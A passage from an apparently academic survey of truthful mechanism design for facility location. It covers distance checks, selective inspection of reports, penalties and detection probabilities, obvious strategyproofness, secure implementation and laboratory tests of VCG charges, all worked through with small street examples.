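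However, the proof does not cover residents who live at the same place. Suppose residents live at 0, 6, 10 and 10. The planner puts the resident at 0 in one group and the other three in a second group, and builds at 0 and 8. Both residents at 10 walk 2. If one of them reports 13, the best groups become {0, 6} and {10, 13}, with sites at 3 and 11.5. She now walks 1.5, which is also the distance from her reported location to the site.

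The two conditions are therefore not always sufficient, though they are when no two residents share a location and no two plans tie. Adding the side check would also make them sufficient, but a planner who knows a resident's exact distance from a facility and which side of it she lives on knows her location.

### Cycles of allowed lies

The distance check removes from the deviation graph every arrow that stands for a lie the check would catch. Ferraioli and colleagues prove that the rule is truthful under the check if and only if, in the remaining graph, every arrow on a cycle has weight zero and every other arrow has weight at least zero. The theorem applies to any problem in which people cannot understate their cost, not just to facility location.

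One direction is immediate, since a graph without negative arrows gives nobody a reason to lie. For the other, write f(t) for the facility assigned to someone who reports t, and suppose that the rule is truthful and a resident at t can report b. Then

|t − f(t)| ≤ |t − f(b)| ≤ |b − f(b)|.

The left inequality holds because the lie does not help her, and the right one holds because she does not understate her distance. An honest resident at b therefore travels at least as far as an honest resident at t, so the honest distance never falls along an arrow. Since a cycle ends where it began, the distance cannot rise along any of its arrows either. Both inequalities are therefore equalities for every arrow on the cycle, and each of these arrows has weight zero.

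With payments, a cycle only has to meet a much weaker condition, that its total weight is at least zero. The arrows between 4 and 5.1 on Street B have weights of −2.9 and +4.9, which add up to +2, so they meet this weaker condition but not the stricter one.

This does not make the check weaker than payments, because it leaves far fewer cycles. On Street B, the check removes both arrows. A resident at 4 who reports 5.1 claims a distance of 0 when it is 1.1. A resident at 5.1 who reports 4 is assigned to the facility at 0 and claims a distance of 4 when it is 5.1. A typical surviving cycle joins two locations that are equally far from a facility and on opposite sides of it, provided the planner builds that facility whichever of the two locations the resident reports.

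### Doing without the side check

Since the side check is the hardest to enforce, a planner may want a rule that needs only the other two conditions. For two facilities, Ferraioli and colleagues propose *MedianFurthest*, in which the planner builds one at the median and the other at the report farthest from it.

Suppose residents live at 0, 2, 10, 19 and 20. The median is 10, and the two ends are equally far from it, so the planner breaks the tie to the right and builds at 10 and 20. The resident at 2 walks 8. She has two ways of bringing a facility to the left-hand side:

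- She can report −1, which makes the left end farther from the median. The planner builds at −1, only 3 from her home, but she has claimed to live at its door, so the distance check catches her.
- She can report 11, which moves the median to 11 and makes the resident at 0 the farthest from it. The planner builds at 0 and 11. The facility at 0 is only 2 from her home, but she has to use the one at 11.

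MedianFurthest has an approximation ratio of about 3n/4 for social cost. It comes close to this ratio when 50 residents live at 0, one at 2, 49 at 3 and one at 4. The planner builds at 2 and 4, and the residents travel 149 in total. If the planner built at 0 and 3, they would travel 2 in total.

MedianFurthest improves little on the two-extremes rule, given that it needs two kinds of enforcement. On a street of 101 residents, its ratio is about 76, while the two-extremes rule has a ratio of n − 2, or 99, and needs no checks. The best lottery also needs no checks, and its ratio is 3.519. MedianFurthest makes sense only for a planner who refuses to choose the sites at random, perhaps because residents may care about more than their average distance.

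Other rules of the same type cannot do much better. MedianFurthest chooses between two fixed pairs of ranks, either leftmost and median or median and rightmost. Ferraioli and colleagues show that the ratio of any rule that chooses between two fixed pairs grows in proportion to n, however the planner chooses and whether or not residents are honest. For example, suppose one resident lives at 0, 49 at 1, 49 at 2 and one at 3. If the two pairs of ranks put the facilities at 0 and 2 or at 1 and 3, the social cost is 50 either way, while the best plan has a social cost of 2.

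They also give a lower bound of 2n/7 for a class of rules that build only at reported locations, even if the planner can check distances exactly. Under these rules, whatever the neighbours report, a resident at some location can tell a lie that passes the checks, leaves her distance unchanged and is not part of any cycle. Her lie might replace a facility at distance 1 to her left with one at distance 1 to her right.

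Their example has 499 residents at −1, 199 at 0, one at 1, and a last resident who can live anywhere. If the last resident lives at 0, the best plan builds at −1 and 0, for a total distance of 1. They argue that a rule in this class would have to either build at −1 and 1, for a total distance of 200, or have an approximation ratio of at least 200.

The argument has a gap because it assumes that a rule with a better ratio never builds at 1 when the last resident reports a place where it does not build. If she reports 1.5, building at −1 and 1 gives a ratio of only about 80, so a rule with a ratio below 200 could choose those locations. The figure of 2n/7 is therefore unproved, as is the paper's broader conjecture that every rule with a constant ratio needs all three conditions if it builds only at reported locations.

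### Restricting only the winners

A planner who uses a lottery needs to enforce much less. Kobbi Nissim and colleagues introduced the idea of restricting which facilities people may use, and Fotakis and Tzamos applied it to the Proportional mechanism. After the first facility, this mechanism builds each new one at the reported location of a resident drawn with probability proportional to their distance from the nearest existing facility. With more than two facilities, the mechanism is not truthful on its own. Fotakis and Tzamos made it truthful for any number of facilities by requiring each resident whose report is drawn to use the facility built there, while everyone else may use any facility.

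To see why this works, suppose the planner has already placed some facilities and a resident lives at distance d from the nearest. Let S be the sum of the other residents' distances. If she is honest, the planner draws her next with probability d/(S + d). If she reports a location at a greater distance D, the probability rises to D/(S + D). But if she is drawn, she has to walk to her false location, which is at least D − d from her home.

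Let A be her average final distance if the planner draws someone else now and she is honest from then on. It is at most d, because she already has a facility that close. Honesty gives her an average distance of

SA / (S + d),

and the lie gives her at least

(SA + D(D − d)) / (S + D).

The second is always larger when D is greater than d. A report that makes her seem closer to the existing facilities does not help either, because it reduces her chance of getting a facility at her home. The same comparison applies to every draw, working back from the last. If she were free to choose which facility to use, she could be drawn at her false location and then use a facility built later near her home, so she might travel less than D − d.

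An honest resident loses nothing under this requirement, since the facility she has to use is where she lives. Cheng and Zhou note that it penalizes only the liars who succeed in getting a facility. The planner has to supervise only as many people as there are facilities. Gravin and Scheder relax the requirement further by letting a resident who gets a facility choose among all those that exist when hers is built, and by letting anyone use private facilities that were there before the planner began.

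For k facilities, the ratio for social cost is at most 4k on any street network or map. Gravin and Scheder show that it can be as high as about ln k, and suspect the true value is closer to ln k than to 4k. For three facilities on a street, the guarantee is 12, while the Product-Gap lottery guarantees 6 without enforcement. For four facilities, the guarantee is 16, while the best lottery without enforcement has a ratio of n. The requirement is therefore most useful to a planner with four or more facilities and many residents.

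Fotakis and Tzamos also considered a planner who can open any number of facilities at the same cost each. Cheng and Zhou report that restricting the winners gives a truthful lottery with a ratio of 8 for this problem.

### Paying residents for the distance they report

A planner who can pay residents but not charge them can use a check on overstated distances. In *Truthfulness on a Budget*, Serafino, Ventre and Vidali (2019) assume that anyone who exaggerates her cost ends up bearing the cost she stated. In their example, a meeting organizer reimburses travel, and someone who claims a higher fare has to spend that amount because she must show a receipt for it.

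If the planner pays each resident the distance she reports, every placement rule becomes truthful. An honest resident breaks even, and nobody can do better. On Street B, the resident at 4 receives 4 and walks 4. If she reports 5.1, her reported distance is zero, so she receives nothing and walks 1.1. Groups cannot gain by lying either, even if their members share the money.

A resident can still do as well by exaggerating as by being honest. Under the midpoint rule on Street A, the resident at 10 who reports 20 receives 10 and must bear a cost of 10, so she breaks even as before. The planner also has to pay out the whole social cost. Serafino and colleagues find that choosing a slightly worse plan does not reduce the budget needed for facility location, at least if deductions from a resident's payment cannot depend on her own report.

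## Inspecting only some of the reports

A planner can often find out where a resident lives by visiting her or asking for a certificate of address, but each check takes time and money. Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015), in *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*, propose *selective verification* to keep the number of checks small. The planner chooses the sites, checks only the reports that determined them, and builds if those reports are true. If any are false, the planner discards them and starts again with the remaining reports.

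The method suits a facility that people want near their homes, because a certificate can show where a resident lives but not that she would rather have the library near her job.

### Two inspections for the midpoint rule

On Street A, with residents at 0, 2 and 10, the midpoint rule needs two inspections, one at each end. Suppose the resident at 10 reports 20. The planner visits her, discards her report and builds at 1, the midpoint of 0 and 2. She travels 9 instead of 5. If she reports 1.5, the planner doesn't inspect her but still builds at 1.

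Every lie therefore has the same effect as sending no report. If the lie is the leftmost or rightmost report, the planner discards it, and otherwise it doesn't affect the site. An honest report either pulls the facility toward the resident or leaves it where it was, so honesty is never worse than lying. Honesty is strictly better for the resident at 10, whom the displacement charge left indifferent.

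Inspections also stop the joint misreport that worked against the displacement charge. If the residents at 0 and 2 both report −6, the planner inspects one of them and discards her report. The other −6 is still at the end of the street, so the planner inspects and discards that too. The facility then goes to 10, as far from both residents as it could be.

Fotakis and colleagues call this property robustness, and the published version, *Mechanism Design with Selective Verification* (2016), calls it immunity. The outcome depends only on the honest reports, so the property holds even if a resident lies out of spite or secretly wants the facility far away. The drawback is that a resident's report is also ignored if she makes an innocent mistake about her address. The planner can't excuse small errors, because residents can also gain from small exaggerations.

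Fotakis and colleagues count inspections on the assumption that everybody is honest, which gives two here. Liars raise the count, and the pair at −6 made the planner carry out three inspections. The method also needs few inspections only when a few reports determine where the facility goes. Under the mean rule every report moves the facility, so the planner would have to inspect everyone.

### A greedy rule for several facilities

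To choose sites for k facilities, the planner can use a *greedy* rule. The first site is the location reported by the first resident on a fixed list. The second is the report farthest from the first site, the third is the report farthest from both, and so on. Before building, the planner inspects the k residents whose reports became sites.

Suppose the resident at 4 is first on the list for Street B, where the others live at 0, 0 and 10. The planner chooses 4 and 10, and the two residents at 0 walk 4. If one of them reported −2.1 and there were no inspections, she would get a facility 2.1 from her home, because −2.1 is farther from 4 than 10 is. The earlier rule with a dictator prevented this lie by overshooting. Here the planner inspects her, discards her report and chooses 4 and 10 again.

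The proof of truthfulness compares each resident's outcome with what she would get by not reporting. Lying gives her the same outcome, because the planner discards her report if she gets a site, and if she doesn't, she was never the farthest from the existing sites and the planner would have made the same choices without her. An honest resident travels nothing if she gets a site, and otherwise is as well off as if she had not reported.

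The greedy rule's ratio for maximum cost is 2 on any street network or map. Let D be the distance from the worst-served resident to her nearest facility. She and the k sites are k + 1 points, each at least D from the others, because each new site was the farthest report at the time. Even the best plan must serve two of these points from the same facility, so someone must travel at least D/2. Street B reaches this limit, since building at 2 and 10 would leave nobody more than 2 from a facility.

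On a network where three long streets meet, no deterministic truthful rule for placing two facilities has a bounded approximation ratio without inspections. Inspecting two reports makes a ratio of 2 possible.

### Lower social cost with a lottery

For the social cost, Fotakis and colleagues combine inspections with the Proportional mechanism, which draws each new site with probability proportional to its distance from the existing ones. The planner again inspects the k residents drawn. If one of them lied, the planner discards her report and draws again from the start. If none of them lied, the honest residents' chances relative to one another are the same as if the liars had not reported. An honest resident can only gain by taking part, because she gets a facility at her location whenever the planner draws her.

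The ratio grows in proportion to the logarithm of k. Fotakis and colleagues take this result from an analysis of a data-clustering method that draws points in the same way. It improves on the guarantee of 4k for the version in which each winner must use the facility built at the location she reported. Both versions choose the same sites when everyone is honest, so the logarithmic guarantee also covers that version, confirming what Gravin and Scheder suspected. Inspections are probably easier to arrange than that requirement is to enforce, since the planner finishes them before building and doesn't have to monitor which facility each person uses.

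Inspecting only the residents at the chosen sites does not make the rule with the lowest social cost truthful. In the earlier example with 18 residents, the resident at 3 brought a facility closer by reporting 31. The new sites, 2 and 30, are the true homes of other residents, so the planner would not inspect her.

### How many inspections a vote needs

Fotakis and colleagues also consider a general vote, in which each person can assign any non-negative value to each of m outcomes and the planner wants the highest total value. Without inspections, no truthful lottery can guarantee more than 1/m of the best total, a share the planner could guarantee by picking an outcome uniformly at random.

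Their *Power mechanism* chooses an outcome with probability proportional to its total reported value raised to some power ℓ. It then makes ℓ draws from the voters, with chances proportional to the value each reported for that outcome, and inspects the people drawn. A voter who exaggerates her support for an outcome makes it more likely to win, but also makes herself more likely to be inspected if it does. With m outcomes and ℓ = ln m/ε, the mechanism achieves at least 1 − ε of the best total. For 100 outcomes and a loss of at most 10%, that is about 46 inspections, regardless of the number of voters.

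The Power mechanism is only nearly truthful, since an agent can still gain a little by lying. Fotakis and colleagues prove that if a truthful mechanism depends only on the total value of each outcome, ignores the units in which people state values, always chooses an outcome, and inspects a vanishing share of a large electorate, then its choice cannot depend on the reports at all. Their two fully truthful mechanisms each give up one of the other conditions instead. One sometimes chooses nothing, and the other depends on the units.

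They also show that any truthful mechanism that guarantees a fixed share of the best total needs a number of inspections that grows at least in proportion to log m. In the proof, each outcome has its own group of voters, who value it at either 1 or almost nothing. Let pₖ be the chance that an outcome wins when k people claim to value it at 1. The planner must inspect each of those k people with probability at least pₖ − pₖ₋₁, or someone who values the outcome at almost nothing would gain by claiming 1. This requires at least k(pₖ − pₖ₋₁) inspections on average. If each group has k real supporters with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, the expected number of inspections across all groups is at least half the mechanism's expected total value, minus a half. With m groups, the largest has about log₂ m supporters, so a fixed share of the best total, and therefore the number of inspections, must grow at least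 in proportion to log m.

This lower bound doesn't apply to facilities, because distances restrict which preferences residents can have. A street has infinitely many possible sites, yet the midpoint rule needs only two inspections. The Power mechanism's guarantee doesn't transfer well to facilities either. If ten residents each value a plan at 100 minus their distance, and the best plan has a total distance of 10, losing 1% of the total value nearly doubles the total distance.

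### Checks that sometimes miss a lie

An inspector may fail to notice a forged certificate. Caragiannis and colleagues give each possible lie its own chance of detection, which can depend on both the true location and the reported one. In their model the planner catches liars only after choosing the site, so a caught liar still gets the site that her lie produced, but she loses any payment due to her and may have to pay a fine.

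Their characterisation starts from the deviation graph and deletes every arrow representing a lie that has some chance of being detected. Payments can then make the rule truthful if and only if the remaining arrows form no negative cycle. The theorem assumes that gains are bounded and that each chance of detection is either zero or above some fixed minimum.

If the planner has at least that minimum chance of catching every lie, no arrows remain, and payments can make any rule truthful. This includes the swap rule, which neither payments nor asymmetric verification alone could make truthful. A resident gains 1 by lying under that rule. If the planner catches 5% of lies, pays every resident 20 and withholds the money from anyone caught, a liar loses an average of 1 in payments, which cancels the gain. The planner needs a large budget, though, and at a detection rate of 1% the payment would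 have to be 100.

The fixed minimum matters because short lies are usually harder to detect. Under the midpoint rule, the resident at 10 gains δ/2 by exaggerating by a small δ. If the chance of detection is proportional to δ, a large enough penalty outweighs the gain from a lie of any length. If it is proportional to δ², halving the lie halves the gain but divides the expected penalty by four, so a short enough lie still benefits the resident, however large the penalty.

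### The chance of detection and the size of the penalty

Suppose the planner on Street A checks before building. The resident at 10 considers reporting 20, which would put the facility at her own location instead of 5 units away. If the planner catches her, the facility goes to 5, as it would under an honest report, and she bears a penalty equivalent to 20 units of distance. If the chance of detection is q, her distance plus penalty averages 25q when she lies, compared with 5 when she is honest. She therefore gains nothing by lying if q is at least 1/5.

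In general, to deter a lie that gains an agent g, the planner must detect it with probability at least g/(g + F), where F is the penalty. If the planner detects the lie only after building, as in the model of Caragiannis and colleagues, the facility stays at the agent's location, so she keeps the gain and the required probability rises to g/F. The table shows both probabilities for the lie that gains 5.

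| Penalty | Chance needed if the planner checks before building | Chance needed if the planner checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No chance is enough |
| 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 20% | 25% |
| 45 | 10% | 11% |
| 95 | 5% | 5.3% |

A planner who can impose no other penalty can discard the lie and build at 1, as in selective verification. A caught liar then travels 9 instead of 5, so a detection chance of 5/9 is enough to remove the expected gain from lying.

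If penalties are capped, longer streets need a higher chance of inspection. Under the midpoint rule, a resident at the end of the street can gain up to half its length by lying. With a penalty of 20, the required chance of inspection is 20% on Street A, 71% if the ends are 100 apart, and 96% if they are 1,000 apart, so no fixed chance below 100% works on every street.

The planner can instead base the probability of inspection on the reports. If the reported ends are R apart, neither end resident can have gained more than R/4 by lying, provided her neighbours are honest. Inspecting each of them with probability R/(R + 4F) is therefore enough. On Street A with honest reports, this probability is 1/9 for each, or 0.22 inspections on average instead of two. If the resident at 10 reports 20, it rises to 1/5, which is just enough to deter her.

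If the planner can't carry out enough inspections, the remaining option is to make big lies less rewarding. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a prize whose winner faces only a limited penalty for a false claim. With few candidates, the best mechanism gives the prize to the candidate with the highest claim, but only allows claims between a minimum and a maximum. With many candidates, it draws the winner at random from a shortlist of everyone whose claim is above a threshold and some of those below it.

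A street planner could restrict the sites in a similar way. With a penalty of 20 and a detection chance of 10%, the planner can deter gains of up to 2.2. If the planner confines the facility to a stretch 2.2 long and builds at the point on it nearest the midpoint, no gain can exceed that limit. However, the site will be poor whenever the residents all live far from that stretch.

### Counting the cost of checks

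Economists usually include the cost of checking reports in the planner's objective. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) consider a planner who allocates one good without using payments. One of their examples is a government choosing which town gets a hospital. Each town knows how much it would benefit from the hospital, and wants it even if the benefit is small.

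Under the best mechanism, the government favours one town. Suppose each town's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and a check costs 1.25. The favoured town gets the hospital without a check unless another town claims a value above 5. In that case the government checks the town with the highest claim and builds there if the claim is true. The threshold is 5 because, at that level, the larger of a town's value and the threshold averages 6.25, which exceeds the town's average value of 5 by exactly the cost of a check.

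Ben-Porath and colleagues also allow limited fines, assuming that every town gains the same from winning. If the fine is F times that gain, the government needs to carry out each check only with probability 1/(1 + F). Street A fits this formula, since the penalty of 20 is four times the gain of 5 and the required chance is 1/5.

The rest of the model fits facility placement less well. The government can deny the hospital to a town that lies about its needs, but a planner cannot keep a liar away from a library that everyone uses. Every town gains the same from a given false claim, whatever its true value, so the government only has to deter the town with the least chance of winning honestly. On Street A, reporting 20 shortens the journey by 5 for someone who lives at 10 but would lengthen it by 2.5 for someone who lives at 5, so the street planner has to consider each true location separately.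 The threshold also depends on how likely each value is, whereas an approximation ratio holds for every list of locations.

*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) comes closer, because its planner chooses between a new policy and the status quo, and the choice affects everyone. People can cast a plain vote with a standard weight, or claim a specific benefit or harm. The planner subtracts the cost of a check from the size of each claim, adds up the votes and reduced claims, and checks a claim only if it is decisive, meaning the result would change if it counted as a plain vote.

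Checking only decisive claims makes honesty best for each person if the others are honest, but not necessarily if others lie. Erlanson and Kleiner give an example with free checks and plain votes that count as 1 or −1. Three people value a new policy at −5, 2 and 2, so if all are honest, the total is −1 and the status quo wins. If one of the two supporters claims 6, her claim is decisive and the planner catches her. If both claim 6, the total is 7, and it would still be positive, at 2, if either claim were counted as a plain vote. Neither claim is therefore decisive, so the planner checks nobody and the new policy wins.

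The pair at −6 on Street A would go undetected in the same way if the planner inspected only decisive reports, because removing either report alone would not move the facility. Selective verification catches them because it inspects whoever is at the end, whether or not their report is decisive.

Imperfect checks limit how much influence the planner can give anyone. If a check reveals the truth with probability p, Erlanson and Kleiner show that no supporter of the policy can be more than 1/(1 − p) times as likely to get her way as the supporter with the lowest chance. If checks work half of the time, a strong claim can at most double that chance. The planner must also check some claims that are not decisive. These results are for two options. When Erlanson and Kleiner let the planner choose any level of a public good, they find the problem much harder with several people and leave it unsolved.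 Choosing a site on a street also involves a continuum of options, and residents disagree about which direction is better.

Noisy checks cause difficulty in related problems too. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies people who report their own results, such as a score in a home exam. It gives a mechanism that is optimal within one class when checks are exact, but only a good compromise between accuracy and the amount of checking when they are noisy.

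### Audits when the decision repeats

A planner who makes the same kind of decision many times can threaten to ignore liars in future instead of fining them. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner who gives a resource to one of K people in each of T rounds. The planner doesn't know how their values are distributed, can audit a winner only after the award, and punishes a liar by ignoring her from then on.

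Auditing every winner with a fixed probability uses more audits than necessary, because people with many rounds ahead already have much to lose if caught lying. Dai and colleagues start with few audits and raise the probability as the end approaches. They also audit infrequent winners more often, and let participants flag a wrong estimate of someone's chance of winning. In one equilibrium, the total loss of value is at most K² however long the process lasts, and the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of T.

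A library is built only once, so its planner can't threaten to ignore a resident in later rounds. That threat is possible with a weekly market that can move along Street A. If the planner ignores the resident at 10, the market goes to 1 instead of 5, which is 4 farther from her each week. Reporting 20 brings the market 5 closer to her for one week. With 50 weeks left after the current one, an audit chance of 2.5% is enough to deter her, but with five weeks left it takes 25%. With one week left, even a certain audit doesn't deter her.

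The same threat does not deter the resident at 2. The market goes to 5 whether or not the planner counts her honest report, so she loses nothing by being ignored. If she reports −6, the market moves to 2 until an audit catches her, which takes 40 weeks on average when the weekly chance of an audit is 2.5%.

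## Checking that a design works with real people

A truthful rule gives the planner honest reports only if residents realise that lying won't help them. A resident who misunderstands the median rule may exaggerate even though she gains nothing by it, and the planner then places the facility using a false location. The planner therefore needs to know how easily people can see that a rule is truthful, and what they report when they can't.

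### Letting residents check the rule

Residents may not believe a planner who says a rule is truthful, and few will read a proof. Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, propose that each resident should be able to check the rule by computer. This is extremely hard or even impossible for arbitrary rules, so they consider the case where the planner places one facility on a street using a rule written as a decision tree. Each branching point compares two residents' reports, and the result determines which branch to follow. Each path ends in a leaf, which gives the site as a fixed weighted average of the reports.

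The mean rule is a single leaf that weights every report equally, and a dictatorship is a single leaf that gives one report all the weight. The median of three reports requires comparisons, and its tree has six leaves.

To check a tree, the computer goes through every resident and every pair of leaves. It looks for a list of locations at which reporting honestly leads to the first leaf, a lie by this resident leads to the second, and the lie brings the facility closer to her. Once her side of the facility before and after the lie is fixed, these conditions are all linear, so a computer can check them quickly with a linear program. There are four combinations of sides, so each pair of leaves takes four programs. The tree for the median of three reports has six leaves, so checking it takes 3 × 6 × 6 × 4 = 432 programs. If none of them has a solution, the rule is truthful on every street.

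The computer has to look at every leaf. Suppose a tree gives resident 1 her favourite site at all leaves except one, where it uses the mean. A check that skipped that leaf would approve an untruthful rule.

The time needed is polynomial in the size of the tree, but some good rules have enormous trees. With 101 residents, a tree for the median must use every resident's report, which takes at least 50 comparisons on every path, so the tree has at least 2⁵⁰ leaves, or more than 10¹⁵. Brânzei and Procaccia prove that the social cost ratio of truthful trees of polynomial size grows at least in proportion to n/log n, and that some tree achieves this rate.

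A small tree does badly because at least one of its paths is short. Suppose a path uses the reports of only 20 out of 1,000 residents. In a truthful tree, the planner must build at the location given in one of those reports, since anyone whose report had only part of the weight could gain by exaggerating slightly. If those 20 residents live near 0 and the other 980 live at 1, the planner builds near 0 and the social cost is about 980. Building at 1 would have reduced the social cost to about 20.

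Lotteries avoid this loss. For any ε between 0 and 1/10, Brânzei and Procaccia give a lottery over small trees that has a ratio of 1 + ε and stays truthful once the draw is known. For example, a rule that takes the median of a random sample of residents needs a tree only for the sample. For maximum cost, a one-leaf dictatorship has the best deterministic ratio, 2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery improves this to 3/2, but it is truthful only in expectation, and Brânzei and Procaccia believe that nobody can check this kind of truthfulness efficiently.

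The argument that the median rule is truthful takes only a couple of sentences, so the huge tree doesn't make the rule hard to trust. The check is more useful for complicated rules with no short proof. Even then, the resident has to trust the program, and she learns that lying is useless but not why.

### Rules that are obviously truthful

In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard called *obvious strategyproofness*. It applies to the whole procedure, including the order in which the planner asks questions. Whenever a resident answers, the worst outcome she could get by being honest must be at least as good as the best she could get by lying. She can then see that honesty is best without considering her neighbours' possible reports one at a time.

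Auctions show why the procedure matters. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is always best. In an auction with a rising price, it is always best to stay in until the price reaches one's value. The two formats lead to the same result when bidders follow these strategies, but people in laboratory experiments are much more likely to do so in the rising-price auction.

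The median rule does not meet Li's standard. If the resident at 10 on Street A reports honestly, both of her neighbours could live at 0, which would put the facility 10 away from her. If she reports 0, both neighbours could live at 10, which would put the facility at her own location. Comparing these two cases is a mistake, because her report doesn't change where her neighbours live, but Li's standard is meant to allow for that kind of mistake.

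Ferraioli and Ventre (2017) prove in *Obvious Strategyproofness Needs Monitoring for Good Approximations* that, whatever order the planner asks the residents in, no obviously truthful mechanism for one facility has a ratio for social cost below n − 1 unless it uses both payments and *monitoring*, a check on exaggerated distances. A dictatorship achieves n − 1 with neither. The planner asks one resident where she lives and builds there, so the resident can see at once that honesty is best.

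| | No payments | Payments allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | n − 1 | n − 1 |
| Monitoring | n − 1 | 1 |

In the proof for mechanisms without payments, the first resident whose answer depends on where she lives knows nothing about the others when she answers. Suppose there are three residents and the ratio is 1.9, just below n − 1 = 2. This resident lives at 10 and could answer as if she lived at 9.

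If she is honest and the other two both live 1,000 to her left, building at distance s from her gives a total distance of s + 2(1,000 − s), while the best site gives 1,000. To keep the total within 1.9 times that minimum, s must be at least 100. If she answers as if she lived at 9 and the other two both live there, the planner has to build at 9, only 1 from her home. Her worst outcome from honesty is therefore much worse than her best outcome from lying. Monitoring doesn't change this, because she has understated her distance from the facility, not exaggerated it.

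Payments alone don't help either. Take the median rule with three residents, and suppose the first answer distinguishes someone at 0 from someone at 1. There are two cases to compare:

- She answers 1 and the others both live at 0. The facility goes to 0, and she pays p.
- She answers 0 and the others both live at 1,000. The facility goes to 1,000, and she pays q.

A resident at 0 bears 1,000 + q in the second case if she answers honestly, but could bear only p by answering 1, so p must be at least 1,000 more than q to keep her honest. A resident at 1 bears 1 + p in the first case if she answers honestly, but could bear 999 + q by answering 0, so p can be at most 998 more than q. No charges satisfy both conditions, for the same reason that no charges could repair the crossing rule. Ferraioli and Ventre extend this argument to every rule with a ratio below n − 1.

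### What monitoring adds

Serafino and colleagues combine monitoring with a payment equal to each resident's reported distance, so an honest resident always breaks even and a liar never does better. A resident therefore doesn't need to think about her neighbours, and Ferraioli and Ventre point out that this makes any placement rule, including the median, obviously truthful. The rule remains obviously truthful if residents report one after another and hear the earlier reports.

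If the planner can't afford to pay residents, it can charge them using what Ferraioli and Ventre call the *interval mechanism*. The planner must know in advance that everyone lives between two points, a and b. It builds at the median and charges each resident b − a minus her reported distance. On Street A, with bounds of 0 and 10, the charges are as follows.

| Resident | Distance | Charge | Total |
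|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Each resident who reports truthfully bears a cost of exactly 10, whatever the others report, and no lie would reduce it. But the planner collects 20 to place a facility whose social cost is 10, and the resident who lives next to it pays the most. If the planner knew only that everyone lived between 0 and 1,000, each resident would bear a cost of 1,000.

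The planner can reduce some charges by asking residents in turn. If the first two of three residents both report 2, the median is 2 whatever the third reports, so the planner doesn't need to charge her. Ferraioli and Ventre design charges that use earlier reports this way. They prove that, if each resident reports her location directly and the planner pays nobody, no lower charges would keep the optimal rule obviously truthful. Even so, almost half of the residents may still have to pay about b − a each.

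These costs are hard to justify for the median rule, which is truthful without payments or monitoring. A planner would need good evidence that residents don't understand the rule before charging them 20 to make its truthfulness more obvious.

### Lies that leave nobody with a reason to change

Even residents who understand a truthful rule may not report honestly. Suppose all three residents on Street A report 100 under the median rule. The facility goes to 100, and no resident can move it by changing only her own report. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a list of reports from which nobody can gain by changing only her own. Honesty never leaves a resident worse off, but it gains her nothing when the other two report 100. Rollmann, in *Voting over Resource Allocation*, describes truth-telling under the median as only "weakly" dominant for this reason.

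Payments can leave the same problem in place. Under the midpoint rule with the displacement charge, the resident at 10 does as well by reporting 20 as by reporting honestly, and the other two then can't gain by misreporting. The reports 0, 2 and 20 are therefore an equilibrium on Street A, and they put the facility at 10 instead of 5.

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, ask which rules avoid all such equilibria. They call a rule *secure* if honesty is always a best strategy and every Nash equilibrium gives the outcome that honest reports would give. They prove that a truthful rule is secure if and only if it passes one test. Whenever residents report falsely and none would change her own cost by switching to the truth alone, the outcome must stay the same when they all switch. The median fails this test because, if all three residents of Street A report 100, no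 single switch to the truth moves the facility, but it moves from 100 to 2 if they all switch.

Saijo and colleagues find that, without payments, every secure rule in a standard model with single-peaked preferences either has a dictator or sometimes picks an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. A planner who accepts a little of this inefficiency can combine the median with the 1% lottery that broke the tie under the displacement charge. Each resident then does strictly better by being honest, whatever the others report, so honesty is the only equilibrium. On Street A, this raises the average social cost from 10 to about 10.03. The incentive to be honest is small, though, and residents may not notice it.

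### A laboratory test of VCG charges

In early experiments with VCG charges, most people did not report truthfully. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) tested the pivot mechanism, which is VCG for a yes-or-no decision. They asked people to report what a public project was worth to them, and the project went ahead if the reported values added up to more than zero. Only about 10% of the reports were truthful, and the experimenters concluded, "we do not believe that the pivot mechanism warrants further practical consideration". In a similar experiment by Kawagoe and Mori (2001), fewer than 20% of people told the truth when they saw only the rules, but nearly half chose a best strategy when they also saw a table of payoffs.

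In *Secure Implementation Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2005) tested whether the trouble came from the many equilibria. They compared VCG for a yes-or-no project, which is not secure, with a secure version of VCG. Saijo and Yamato (2007) describe the design and results in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation").

The experiment had four sessions of 20 people each, two in Tokyo in 1998 and two at Purdue University in 2003. Each place held one session for each mechanism. In every round, each person chose a number from 1 to 25 and faced a new partner, for eight rounds in Tokyo and ten at Purdue. This gave 180 pairs of choices for each mechanism. Participants saw only tables of payoffs, so they didn't have to understand the rules behind them.

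The secure mechanism closely resembles facility location. One person's favourite point was 12 and the other's was 17, and each lost the square of her distance from the chosen point. The planner chose the mean of the two reports, which minimizes the sum of the squares, and charged each person the loss that the other would suffer according to her report. If a person at x reports r and her partner reports s, her loss plus her charge is

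((r − x)² + (s − x)²) / 2.

Only the first term depends on her report, and it is zero when she tells the truth. Any lie costs her something, whatever her partner does. (Rounding in the tables removed this cost for some lies of one unit.)

In the yes-or-no mechanism, one person valued the project at −6 and the other at 8, so it should have gone ahead. Most lies did not lower the liar's payoff, because they didn't change the decision. Of the 625 possible pairs of choices, 327 were equilibria, and in 165 of these the project did not go ahead.

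Both members of a pair chose a best strategy in 146 of 180 cases (81%) under the secure mechanism and in 90 of 180 (50%) under the other. If partners chose independently and were equally likely to choose a best strategy, about 90% and 71% of individuals would have done so. The difference in pair rates between the mechanisms was significant at the 10% level or better in eight of the ten rounds.

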